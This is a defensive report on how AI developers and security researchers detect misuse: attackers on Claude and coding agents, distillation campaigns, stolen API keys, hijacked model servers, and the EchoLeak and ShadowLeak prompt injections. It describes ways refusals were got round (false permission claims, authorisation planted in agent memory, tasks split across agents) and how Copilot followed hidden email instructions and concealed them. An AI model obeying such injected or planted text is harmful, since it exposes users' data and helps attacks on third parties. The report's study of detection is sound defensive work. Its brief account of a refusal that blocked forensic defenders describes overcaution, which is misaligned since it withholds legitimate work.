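Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the threat posed by the actor, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. It measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

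Investigators have traditionally judged attackers by their technical skill and the number of techniques they use, but neither ranks these accounts well by risk. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the risk score, after the team removed skill from the score to avoid comparing it with itself. For the number of techniques, the correlation was 0.27. Squaring these correlations shows that skill can account for about 8% of the variation in risk, and the number of techniques for about 7%.

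The number of techniques an actor used was a poor signal of skill or risk, probably because Claude now supplies techniques that attackers once had to learn. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, similar to dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. The choice of interface was also a poor signal of risk, since the 80% of actors who used Claude Code were about as risky as those who used only the chat window or the API.

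The stage of the attack at which people used Claude was more informative. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this gap probably arises because the score counts impact, and someone moving through a live network is already doing harm. The signal is also becoming less useful as more attackers use Claude at that stage. From the first half of the study to the second, the use of Claude for finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and for automated data theft by 6.2%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

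Guru and colleagues expect the software that attackers build around a model to be a more lasting marker. They argue that GTG-1002 was unusual because its framework chained the stages of an attack with little human input. ATT&CK has no entry for this. Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE and developing signals for autonomous execution over many steps.

This marker may not stay useful for long either. Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described publicly available attack frameworks, such as PentAGI, that give anyone who downloads them much of the same structure. Two of the groups Anthropic investigated had used such frameworks. Anthropic also cautioned that autonomy and harm are separate matters. A human had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so a monitor that looked only for autonomous attacks would have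 missed them.

### The accounts that Anthropic did not catch

The 832 accounts are a sample of attackers whom Anthropic caught, and they may differ from the ones it missed. The rise in risk from 33% to 56% may therefore not reflect a change in attackers. The same rise would appear if attackers had not changed between the two periods but Anthropic's chance of catching a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one, had grown to about two and a half times its earlier level.

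Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed, but they point out that more of the accounts were used to ask for help with work inside live networks, which suggests a real change in behaviour. This is reasonable evidence, though it comes from the same sample, so new classifiers that were better at recognising such work would also have made it seem more common.

Choosing accounts with plenty of detail introduces another bias. An attacker who divides a campaign among many accounts leaves little evidence in each one, so the study may leave out the people who were best at avoiding detection. The study also has no comparison group of harmless accounts. Lateral movement may be a good sign of a dangerous attacker among people Anthropic has already banned, but the study can't show how many innocent customers a monitor for it would flag. The study can't give a true positive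 rate for any signal either.

### Malware that agents rebuild

Security products often recognise malware by static signatures, fixed patterns such as a sequence of bytes in a known malicious file. An attacker can evade a signature by changing the file, but this used to take skilled work for each new signature. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group that had automated this work. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and links it to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies have attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

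GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware. If a product detected it, the agents kept modifying and rebuilding the malware until it went undetected. The group then put the new version on disposable servers, ready for use. Some of the group's malware also froze security updates on the victim's computer to block new detection signatures.

Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders can deploy them. It doesn't say how long a rebuild took or how often one succeeded, so we can't tell from this case whether a signature now lasts days or minutes, but we have good reason to expect it to stop working sooner than before. That makes published indicators, which critics had wanted in 2025, less useful for prevention. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking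 operations*, notes that Anthropic did publish indicators this time but gave no overall figures on the scale of misuse. Companies can still search their old logs for these indicators to find past intrusions, even if the attackers have since replaced every file and server listed.

Attackers who rebuild their malware still want the same things from a victim. GTG-20006 registered its own devices in victims' cloud systems and exported mailboxes in bulk. It also changed the records that direct internet traffic at companies providing hotel Wi-Fi. If a victim keeps good identity and control-plane logs, actions like these should appear in them whichever version of the malware the attackers used. Defenders have to check those logs quickly, because in another case in the report, criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud environment in roughly three hours.

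The model's developer may also be able to see the rebuilding itself, when a user repeatedly asks for changes to a project after a security product has flagged it. Anthropic found a similarly regular pattern in how GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group, used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products. The group's tool calls included thousands of requests, often back to back, to a decompiler, a program that turns finished software back into readable code. Many legitimate researchers also use decompilers, so a developer would need to know what the group did with its findings.

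### Logs from the attackers' own machines

Coding agents also keep logs on the user's computer, and attackers sometimes leave these where others can find them. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat intelligence group, published an analysis of prompt logs from machines running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos's Nick Biasini said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online.

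Talos found that the attackers rarely needed sophisticated tricks. Many just claimed to own the target or have permission to test it. Others described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. One fraudster wrote a claim of authorisation into the agent's persistent memory so that it would apply to every later session. A reviewer of one of those sessions might find no attempt to persuade the model, because the attacker had made it earlier, in a different file.

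Attackers also split their work across sessions and files, as GTG-1002 had. The makers of a toolkit called Hephaestus took this furthest, dividing each operation among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which was given the whole objective, and wording the agents' instructions neutrally. The operators broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models had objected.

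The model sometimes objected too late to make a difference. One person asked for help with a tool to flood a target with traffic, supposedly to test the defences of a home network. The model helped, and began to push back only after the basic tool was finished, probably because so many devices were connecting to it. The person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

A second set of logs gives a rough count of how often safeguards intervened. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the research group OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server that an attacker had taken over, which recorded breaches of at least 14 companies. Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one, mostly when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data.

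That is at most about one block per 100 sessions, much like the weak check in the invented example above. Ten blocks would still have been good reason to examine everything else this person was doing, but linking his sessions may have been difficult because he used copies of Claude Code taken from other people. He was also careless enough to ask Claude to edit a CV containing his full name and location, and he later confirmed his home internet address to it.

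Logs like these show when a model refused or a safeguard blocked a request, but not whether the provider had silently flagged the account and begun an investigation. Talos therefore has good evidence that refusals often failed to stop attackers, but much weaker evidence about how many attackers the providers noticed. Its sample is also skewed towards people who carelessly exposed their own files. An attacker who left no files exposed and avoided Anthropic's attention would appear in neither the Talos logs nor the 832 banned accounts.

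### Authorised testers produce the same traffic

Some of the logs Talos recovered seem to come from people doing legitimate work. One user set up an agent for a private bug bounty programme and gave it lists of the systems it was allowed to test and the payment for each kind of flaw. The agent produced more than 40 findings, and Talos judged that the user was probably a genuine researcher.

Another case was harder to judge because Talos, even with the full prompts and commands, could not establish whether a client had agreed to the activity. A Brazilian Portuguese speaker kept test spreadsheets and had a report bearing a security company's name, which suggests real consultancy work. But the same person had an agent try about 1.9 million passwords against a login page. They also had it test passwords on a shared server after acknowledging that the server did not belong to the target.

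Authorised security tests and real attacks can produce the same prompts and tool calls, which limits a monitor's precision however good its classifier is. If there are ten authorised tests for every real attack, a monitor that flags every session with this pattern and nothing else will have a precision of only about 9%. Separating the two requires knowing whether the target's owner agreed to the test, and the session contains only the user's word for that.

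A developer can also try to get that fact by verifying users. Anthropic now sends riskier requests that could serve either attackers or defenders through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved security professionals continue their work. If most testers join, the remaining suspicious sessions will be more likely to be malicious, so alarms about them will be more precise. But attackers will also have more reason to seek approved accounts, and the September report mentions groups trying to reach restricted models through trusted access programmes.

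Refusing all such requests would avoid the need to tell testers from attackers, but it would also hurt defenders. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this harm the "safety penalty" and gives the example of a cloud model that refused to analyse forensic data for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a breach in July 2026. The OALABS researchers also thought broader refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, because attackers can switch to a less restrictive model.

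### Models that no provider can see

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately and remove its safeguards. The developer then has no account to link, no prompts to classify and no record of tool calls. The developer can publish a classifier or an activation probe with the model, but an attacker has no reason to turn it on.

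Talos observed a Spanish-speaking operator who spent a lot of time trying to persuade one model to look for weaknesses in apps that run inside Telegram. When the model kept refusing, the operator switched to an uncensored one, which did the work without objection. In at least one case, the agent then copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users. The first model's provider might have seen only a series of refusals and counted them as a success.

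Nobody knows how many attackers use only private models. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group with private models had little reason to use Claude, and suggested that GTG-1002 wanted Anthropic to notice it. A simpler explanation is that Claude worked better than the private models. As open-weight models improve, attackers will have less reason to use Claude, so a fall in attacks detected on Claude could simply mean that attackers have moved to other models.

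When attackers use private models, defenders have to rely on records from the victims and the companies whose machines the attackers use. Biasini advises companies to log the movements of AI agents on their own networks and to set up honeypots, decoy systems built to attract intruders. Legitimate users have almost no reason to touch a honeypot, so an alarm from one is unusually likely to be real, whichever model the attacker is running.

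## Copying a model through its own interface, 2026

When a rival developer copies Claude, most of the evidence is in Anthropic's records, in requests that look like ordinary work. Attackers who use Claude to break into other companies also leave traces in their victims' logs.

Distillation is often legitimate, and developers routinely use a large "teacher" model to train a cheaper "student". *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates authorised from adversarial uses. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when it is a covert, industrial-scale campaign conducted without the model developer's permission.

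*DistillGuard* (2026), which tests defences against distillation, assumes that a provider can't tell a single distillation query from a legitimate one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. A bank might send the same prompt, and it became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

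### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its September report, which also covers the cyber operations described above, added campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The exchange counts in the table are minimums.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Material sought |
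|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | 150,000 | No figure | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February | 3.4 million | Hundreds | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | 13 million | No figure | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April | 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Claude's versions of Xiaomi users' sessions |
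| Alibaba | May–July | 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning text, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May–July | 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day relay | Reasoning text, answers to customers |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days, June–July | 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | Reasoning text, later cyber skills |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July | 12.1 million | No figure | Reasoning text, answers to customers |

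Anthropic gave no September totals for the other two developers. It says SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. It also infers that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect such conversations. In both cases the requests came from real users with their own purposes, and nothing in a request would show that someone later kept or sold the answer.

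The Alibaba total is hard to reconcile with an earlier count. In a June letter, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives the period as 22 April to 5 June, or about 640,000 exchanges a day. Taken at face value, the two totals imply at least 122 million exchanges in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. The campaign's pace may have more than tripled after Anthropic knew about it, or Anthropic may since have linked Alibaba to older traffic that the letter left out.

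### Why limits on each account fail

Suppose a provider lets each account send 1,000 requests a day, and a rival opens 10,000 accounts that send 500 each. Every account stays under its limit, but together they send 5 million requests a day. If the provider cuts the limit to 250, it will also restrict honest customers who need more than that, and the rival can get back to 5 million by opening another 10,000 accounts.

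Actual campaigns differ widely in the number of exchanges per account per day. Alibaba's averaged up to about 850 at its peak. Moonshot's relay sent almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days, or about six per account per day. A per-account limit low enough to stop that would make the service useless to most people.

Counting requests across all accounts works better, but only if the provider knows what to count. Suppose the service also handles 500 million harmless requests a day, and one in 100,000 of these uses a particular prompt template. That makes 5,000 requests, so a rival who uses the same template in all 5 million of its own requests multiplies the count by about a thousand. If the rival rewords every prompt, the provider may be able to count only by subject. If 2% of harmless requests are on that subject, the campaign raises the total from 10 million to 15 million, which a popular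 new programming tool could also do. But if the rival's accounts share payment cards in groups of 50, each group sends 25,000 requests a day, and the provider can notice that volume without reading any of the requests.

### Signals that appear across accounts

Payment and network records can link accounts regardless of what their users ask the model. Anthropic found shared payment methods among the accounts it traced to DeepSeek. However, one company card can pay for a whole department, and thousands of people in an office or university can share one internet address. Linked accounts can also belong to a reseller. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so proxy services open accounts elsewhere and resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so a correct link between two accounts was weak evidence of what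 either user was doing.

Timing is harder for a campaign to disguise, because software has to decide which account sends the next request. If eight copies of a program share 40 accounts and each waits for an answer before continuing, at most eight accounts are busy at once, and that number varies much less than it would for 40 unrelated people. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested this using only the start and finish time of each request. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the method could usually find the rest within 20 minutes, ranking a campaign account above an unrelated one in 92–100% of pairings for several kinds of software. It did much worse without known accounts, and a blind search for planted campaigns failed on real production traffic. Khilar also notes that timing can show that accounts share machinery but not why, since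 a company that spreads its own jobs over several accounts produces the same timing pattern.

Alibaba's software added the same fixed prompt to every request. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) credits this prompt with linking the accounts, but Anthropic describes the prompt without saying that investigators used it to find them. Repeated text is easy to search for, but popular applications also produce a lot of it. For example, a free coding tool that asks users to supply their own API keys will send identical instructions from thousands of otherwise unrelated accounts.

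A narrow focus on a few valuable skills is also visible only when accounts are examined as a group. Khilar planted simulated distillation campaigns in real chat traffic and looked for accounts whose topics shifted together. Monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost nothing. On later data not used to design them, the group monitors caught campaigns built from a maths dataset in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. But in development tests, harmless groups running a standard maths benchmark from three or ten accounts set off one of these monitors in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as distillation did. A large customer comparing models before buying one would behave much like these harmless groups.

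The planted accounts also made up 14–50% of the accounts in each test. Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns while keeping false alarms low when the share was 2.5% or less. The 10,000 accounts in the example above would be only 1% of a service with a million accounts. A campaign that grows slowly is also harder to detect, because it becomes part of the history that the monitor treats as normal. Slow growth cut the best detector's success rate from 98% to 32%.

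Requests for reasoning text are closer to what a distiller wants, because the written steps teach a student model more than the final answer does. For this reason, Anthropic now gives users only a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports Anthropic's own comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A student trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

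A request for a model's reasoning can be innocent. Teachers ask for worked steps, and programmers ask an agent why it changed a file. A long series of failed attempts to get the hidden reasoning has fewer innocent explanations, though safety researchers may run similar tests. Anthropic describes one developer that sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and then used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign. A provider that noticed the initial requests would have had a chance to act before most of the copying took place.

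Moonshot's relay is probably the hardest case for every signal except payment and network records. Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded questions from users of its Kimi models to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some for training. Real people wrote the questions, so they were as varied as those of any other users. Khilar argues that if relayed traffic has the same statistical pattern as ordinary traffic, no monitor can separate the two from queries alone. The patterns may well differ, though, and the study did not simulate a relay. DeepSeek, for example, is said to have forwarded requests only from selected users of coding tools, which might leave a detectable skew.

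### Tracing accounts to a company

To name a developer, Anthropic has to connect the accounts to people or machines outside its own service. In February Anthropic said it had done this with high confidence, using internet addresses, request metadata (details attached to a request besides its text) and infrastructure. In some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors helped. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also switch on launch day, so the move is only weak evidence for the attribution.

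Even a correct name in the metadata shows only that someone at a company used Claude, or that somebody used that person's details, not that the company trained a model on the answers. The content of some sessions is better evidence of training. According to Anthropic, Zhipu had Claude clean up captured reasoning for training, and SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It doesn't explain how it knows, but Alibaba was using Claude to develop its training infrastructure at the time, and Anthropic may have learned it from those sessions.

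Shared proxies make it risky to attribute all of an account's traffic to one company. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so assigning all of those accounts' traffic to Alibaba would overstate its total.

Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a proxy network before acting, instead of banning accounts one at a time. Waiting gives the campaign more time to collect answers, but banning only some of its accounts may achieve little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Such a move is a signal that the accounts are linked, since unrelated accounts would not be expected to become busier when others disappear. Khilar proposes that the provider test for this by slowing a suspected group at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations,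 this caught every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged a legitimate team with backup accounts 82–98% of the time.

### The defences of October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90–99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) says the measure is the number of reasoning tokens extracted. That number can include only extraction that Anthropic detects, so a distiller who switched to an undetected method would make the defences look more effective than they are. Still, some of the decline is probably real, because part of the defence doesn't depend on detecting distillers. 许 explains that API accounts created after 31 August can't edit the conversation history before Claude's reasoning on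 certain newer models, which blocks a common way of extracting that reasoning.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack, and says its classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%. On 24 September it resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards that meet that standard, so honest users pay for some requests that were blocked by mistake.

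Any such rate depends on knowing which users were honest. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) found no public labelled dataset of adversarial use, so it built a simulated one. A detector scored 0.993 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and attacks caught when graded against the true labels, but 0.313 when graded against the labels a real safety team would have. A correct alarm about a distiller counts as a false positive if the team has never identified that distiller.

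*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a different approach, which would make extra accounts less useful by linking the random choices behind a model's answers to similar questions from different accounts. Each account still gets answers with the usual quality and variety, but the combined answers contain less new information for training a student model.

### What outsiders can verify

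Chinese officials reject the accusations. After the US National Security Agency, FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory on 8 September, China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation was a neutral practice that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The foreign ministry urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

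*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who says distillation is widely used and calls the charge an attempt to hold China back. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the article was published in June. Anthropic accepts that distillation is common but objects to the fake accounts and lack of permission, which a general defence of the technique doesn't address.

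Outsiders can't settle that dispute because Anthropic has published mostly totals and descriptions, not the account records behind them. The US advisory names six companies and, according to MeriTalk, describes billions of tokens taken over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. It may rely partly on the same providers' logs, so it may not be independent confirmation. According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks in February, and Google's involved 100,000 queries to Gemini. Their reports make it less likely that Anthropic misread its traffic, although all three companies compete with the developers they accuse.

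The relay claims are easier to test from outside. A Kimi or DeepSeek customer could compare the service's answers with Claude's, much as customers already test for unannounced model changes. A negative result would mean little if the company forwarded only selected requests, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did. The companies' server logs would be better evidence, and a Chinese authority may be able to get them. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator is investigating whether the two companies sent sensitive user data to Claude.

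## Stolen model access and hijacked agents, 2025–2026

Distillers had to open thousands of false accounts, but an attacker who steals an API key can use a real customer's account, which has a history of payments and harmless use. An attacker can also take over a legitimate agent without any credentials by planting instructions in something the agent will read. In both cases the logs show the activity under the legitimate customer's account, and an investigator has to work out that someone else is in control.

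### A key used for three weeks

Anthropic describes criminals, apparently affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who collected AI API keys while breaking into companies. They used one stolen key for about three weeks in attacks on other organisations, compromising a French retail chain, probing an identity platform and continuing an attack on a non-profit. All the keys came from customers' systems, not Anthropic's.

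A thief can resell a stolen key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and the provider's records attribute the activity to the owner. If the owner sends 100,000 harmless requests a day and the thief adds 500, the account's traffic is still 99.5% harmless, so it looks much less suspicious than an account opened last week for the same attack. Linking sessions by account helps expose an attack split into small pieces, but with a stolen key it mixes the thief's sessions with the owner's.

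Someone using a stolen API key sends requests straight to the provider, so they don't appear in the owner's application logs. The owner can see them only in the provider's usage records and on the bill. A company that counts the requests its applications send can subtract that number from the provider's count to find the extra ones. If its applications send 100,000 requests a day, another 500 would be invisible on a chart of daily volume, but the subtraction would show them. A developer's test script could also have sent them, so the check works best when each application has its own key.

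A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys. According to Anthropic, the hacktivist built a scanner that found keys in public containers (packaged software that anyone can download) and checked that they worked. A local proxy then rotated the work among the keys so that it blended in with the owners' traffic, since each owner's usage changes less when an attacker has more keys.

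### Changes in location, cost and task

If an API key normally stays on a company's servers, its requests come from a few familiar IP addresses, and a request from anywhere else is good evidence of theft. It can also mean that the company has moved to another cloud region or that a developer is travelling. A key shared by a whole department may have no normal location.

Login records may also look normal. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes a fake portal that tricked people into pasting in data containing an active access token. The attackers could use the token without a password or a second login check, so a monitor that looks for failed logins would have found none.

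Security researchers call the theft of model access LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports cases that cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes a case from the same research in which an attacker made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, or more than 17 a second. The attacker supplied a service that resold access for about $60 a month, and the victim incurred nearly $1 million in costs.

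A jump like that is easy to see if someone is monitoring for it. Some victims' costs exceeded $100,000 a day. At that rate, a thief would use up a $50,000 monthly budget in 12 hours, so a review of the monthly bill would come far too late. A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody recognises the theft, but it can shut down a company's product on its busiest day.

Costs also jump when a company launches a product or gives its programmers coding agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for users whose costs rise without a matching rise in completed tasks. A successful launch raises both, but a thief raises only the cost, because the stolen usage completes no tasks in the owner's application. A legitimate agent stuck in a loop produces the same pattern, which the owner would also want to know about.

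Cost alarms miss small thefts. Markovic reports that one group tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts. A thief who also kept later requests small could stay below the alert threshold for weeks.

Control-plane logs can reveal some thefts before the cost rises. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes several incidents in which attackers switched on model services that the victim had never used. At a company with no AI projects on that cloud, a log entry showing this is strong evidence of theft, although an employee may be trying out a model without telling the security team. One attacker repeatedly created and deleted service accounts (accounts meant for programs) while watching the victim's charges on the billing page. No account lasted long enough to build up a suspicious history. The repeated creation and deletion formed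 a pattern in the logs, but automated deployment systems produce a similar one.

The content of the requests may also change when a key is stolen. If a key has only been used to answer shoppers' questions and someone starts using it to write code that exploits servers, the provider has good reason to call the owner. But the company may have added a feature or hired penetration testers, and a thief using a security firm's key might request the same kinds of tasks as the firm.

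Revoking a stolen key doesn't always end the theft, because the criminals Anthropic investigated also created new keys inside victims' accounts. The owner also needs to search the identity logs, from the first suspicious request onward, for anything the thief created.

### Agents that run on other people's models

An attacker doesn't need a key if a company has put a model server on the internet without a password. In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an agent that searches for such servers and uses them to plan attacks. The agent's operators had sent their complete instructions to a Symantec honeypot that summer, believing it was a real model (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*).

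The request defined about 74 tools for tasks such as scanning the internet, copying databases and controlling a botnet. It told the model to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking for human approval, and described reading passwords and keys as ordinary development work. The honeypot didn't run any of the tools, so the capture is good evidence of what the operators wanted but not of how well the agent works.

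Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, adds that the hijacked model only does the planning, while the attackers' own software scans and breaks into the systems of separate victims. The model's owner could therefore check the server's outgoing connections and find no attack, because the server only receives requests and returns text. If the owner runs the model on its own hardware, there is also no provider bill to show the extra use, which appears instead as busy processors and slower answers.

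The text of the requests is much better evidence, because a single captured request can show the whole operation. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* explains that these servers generally keep no memory between calls, so the attacker's software has to resend the agent's instructions, conversation and tools every time. In March 2026 Zenity's decoys received a 140,000-character prompt from someone directing an agent at a French auction site, and another person's request defined 150 hacking tools. A third person connected OpenAI's Codex through a proxy that accepted a placeholder key, and accidentally revealed a GitHub account name in the request's metadata.

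An owner who doesn't store request text can still record its size, the number of tools, and whether the request used a placeholder key or named a model the server doesn't host. But ordinary coding agents also send long prompts with many tools, and a colleague may have mistyped a model's name. The 150 hacking tools could also be legitimate on a security team's server, since they come from an open-source package included in Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing.

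Exposed servers also receive a lot of scanning. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that 14 decoy servers received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. About three quarters of the requests only took inventory, for example by listing the available models. Only around 6% of the addresses, or roughly 680, ever sent a request for a model to generate anything. An alarm for every unfamiliar address would have gone off for all 11,312, so an alarm for unfamiliar addresses that request generated text would be far more useful, although on a real server some of those addresses would belong to new customers.

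Blocking an address after an alarm may do little. A day after Symantec's honeypot received the agent's instructions, a second request came from a different address and asked the model to decode a hidden script that installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

### EchoLeak and the email that Copilot obeyed

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal data by sending an employee one email. They called this prompt injection attack EchoLeak. The employee didn't have to click on anything, or even open the email.

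*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded as a normal business request to the employee who received it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions, putting sensitive details from those documents into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software tried to load the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker. The instructions also included not mentioning the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

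Each step left a record that looked fairly normal:

| Step | Possible record | Why it looked normal |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Mail log and injection classifier | It had no malware, and the text seemed addressed to a person |
| Copilot retrieves it | List of retrieved documents | Employees often ask about emails from outsiders |
| The answer includes the image | Output log | The link was in a format that Microsoft's filter didn't remove |
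| The software loads the image | Employee's network log | The request went to a Microsoft Teams address |
| Teams contacts the attacker's server | Microsoft's network log | The Teams service fetches previews of outside pages |

First contact with an unfamiliar address is often a useful sign that data is being stolen. Here, that contact could have appeared in Microsoft's records while the customer's network log showed only connections to Microsoft. Detecting the theft by monitoring for unexpected tool calls would also have been difficult, because Copilot only searched and answered, as the employee had asked.

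Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June, saying it had no evidence that attackers had used it. This is moderately reassuring, because Microsoft had known exactly what to look for since January and controlled the Teams service. But a search could cover only the records Microsoft had kept, and no customer could have fully repeated it.

A related attack, ShadowLeak, left the customer even less evidence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how hidden text in an email instructed ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing their contents. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the visit could be missing from both the user's browser and the customer's security records. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. A monitor at OpenAI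 could have seen the new address, but research agents routinely visit unfamiliar websites, so the visit might not have stood out.

### Prompt injection by criminals in 2026

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak were demonstrations by researchers, but Anthropic describes a real attack by a Russian-speaking criminal on a company that sells AI services. The attacker planted instructions in the sandbox where the company automatically ran evaluations, which exposed the credentials stored there, including working API keys for several AI providers. The attacker then switched automatically to the stolen keys and continued to attack the company and other targets. A later campaign from the same machines used similar techniques against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

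Anthropic doesn't disclose the injected text or which record exposed the theft. Suspicious text would probably have been a weak signal, since evaluators may put strange instructions in a sandbox on purpose. An evaluation job that read production keys and sent them to an outside address would be a stronger signal, unless the job was meant to call those providers. The company could also have left a decoy key in the sandbox as a honeypot.

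The switch between keys is another possible signal. A provider that serves both the attacker and the victim could see the same work stop on one key and resume on another. Customers also produce this pattern when they replace their own keys, but then both keys usually belong to the same organisation.

Injected instructions can come from legitimate companies. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the company said it would stop sending agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions, which it had used as an anti-abuse measure. A monitor that trusted content from well-known vendors would have ignored these prompts, although a customer would probably want to know that its agent had received them.

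### Tracing an action back to its instruction

To recognise an injection, an investigator needs to know where each piece of text in the model's input came from. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches a mailbox and finds an email claiming that the search failed and asking it to delete a project folder. If the log records only the user's request and the deletion, the agent seems to have malfunctioned. If the log also records the retrieved email and its sender, the investigator can easily see that the email prompted the deletion.

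A request to search doesn't call for a deletion, so a monitor could flag the tool call even without recognising the email as malicious. But agents also take many legitimate steps that nobody asked for. A coding agent asked to fix a date bug might install a missing package, which would be both an unrequested tool call and a first contact with a new address. A monitor can reasonably weigh unexpected calls by what they can do, treating a deletion or an upload more seriously than another search.

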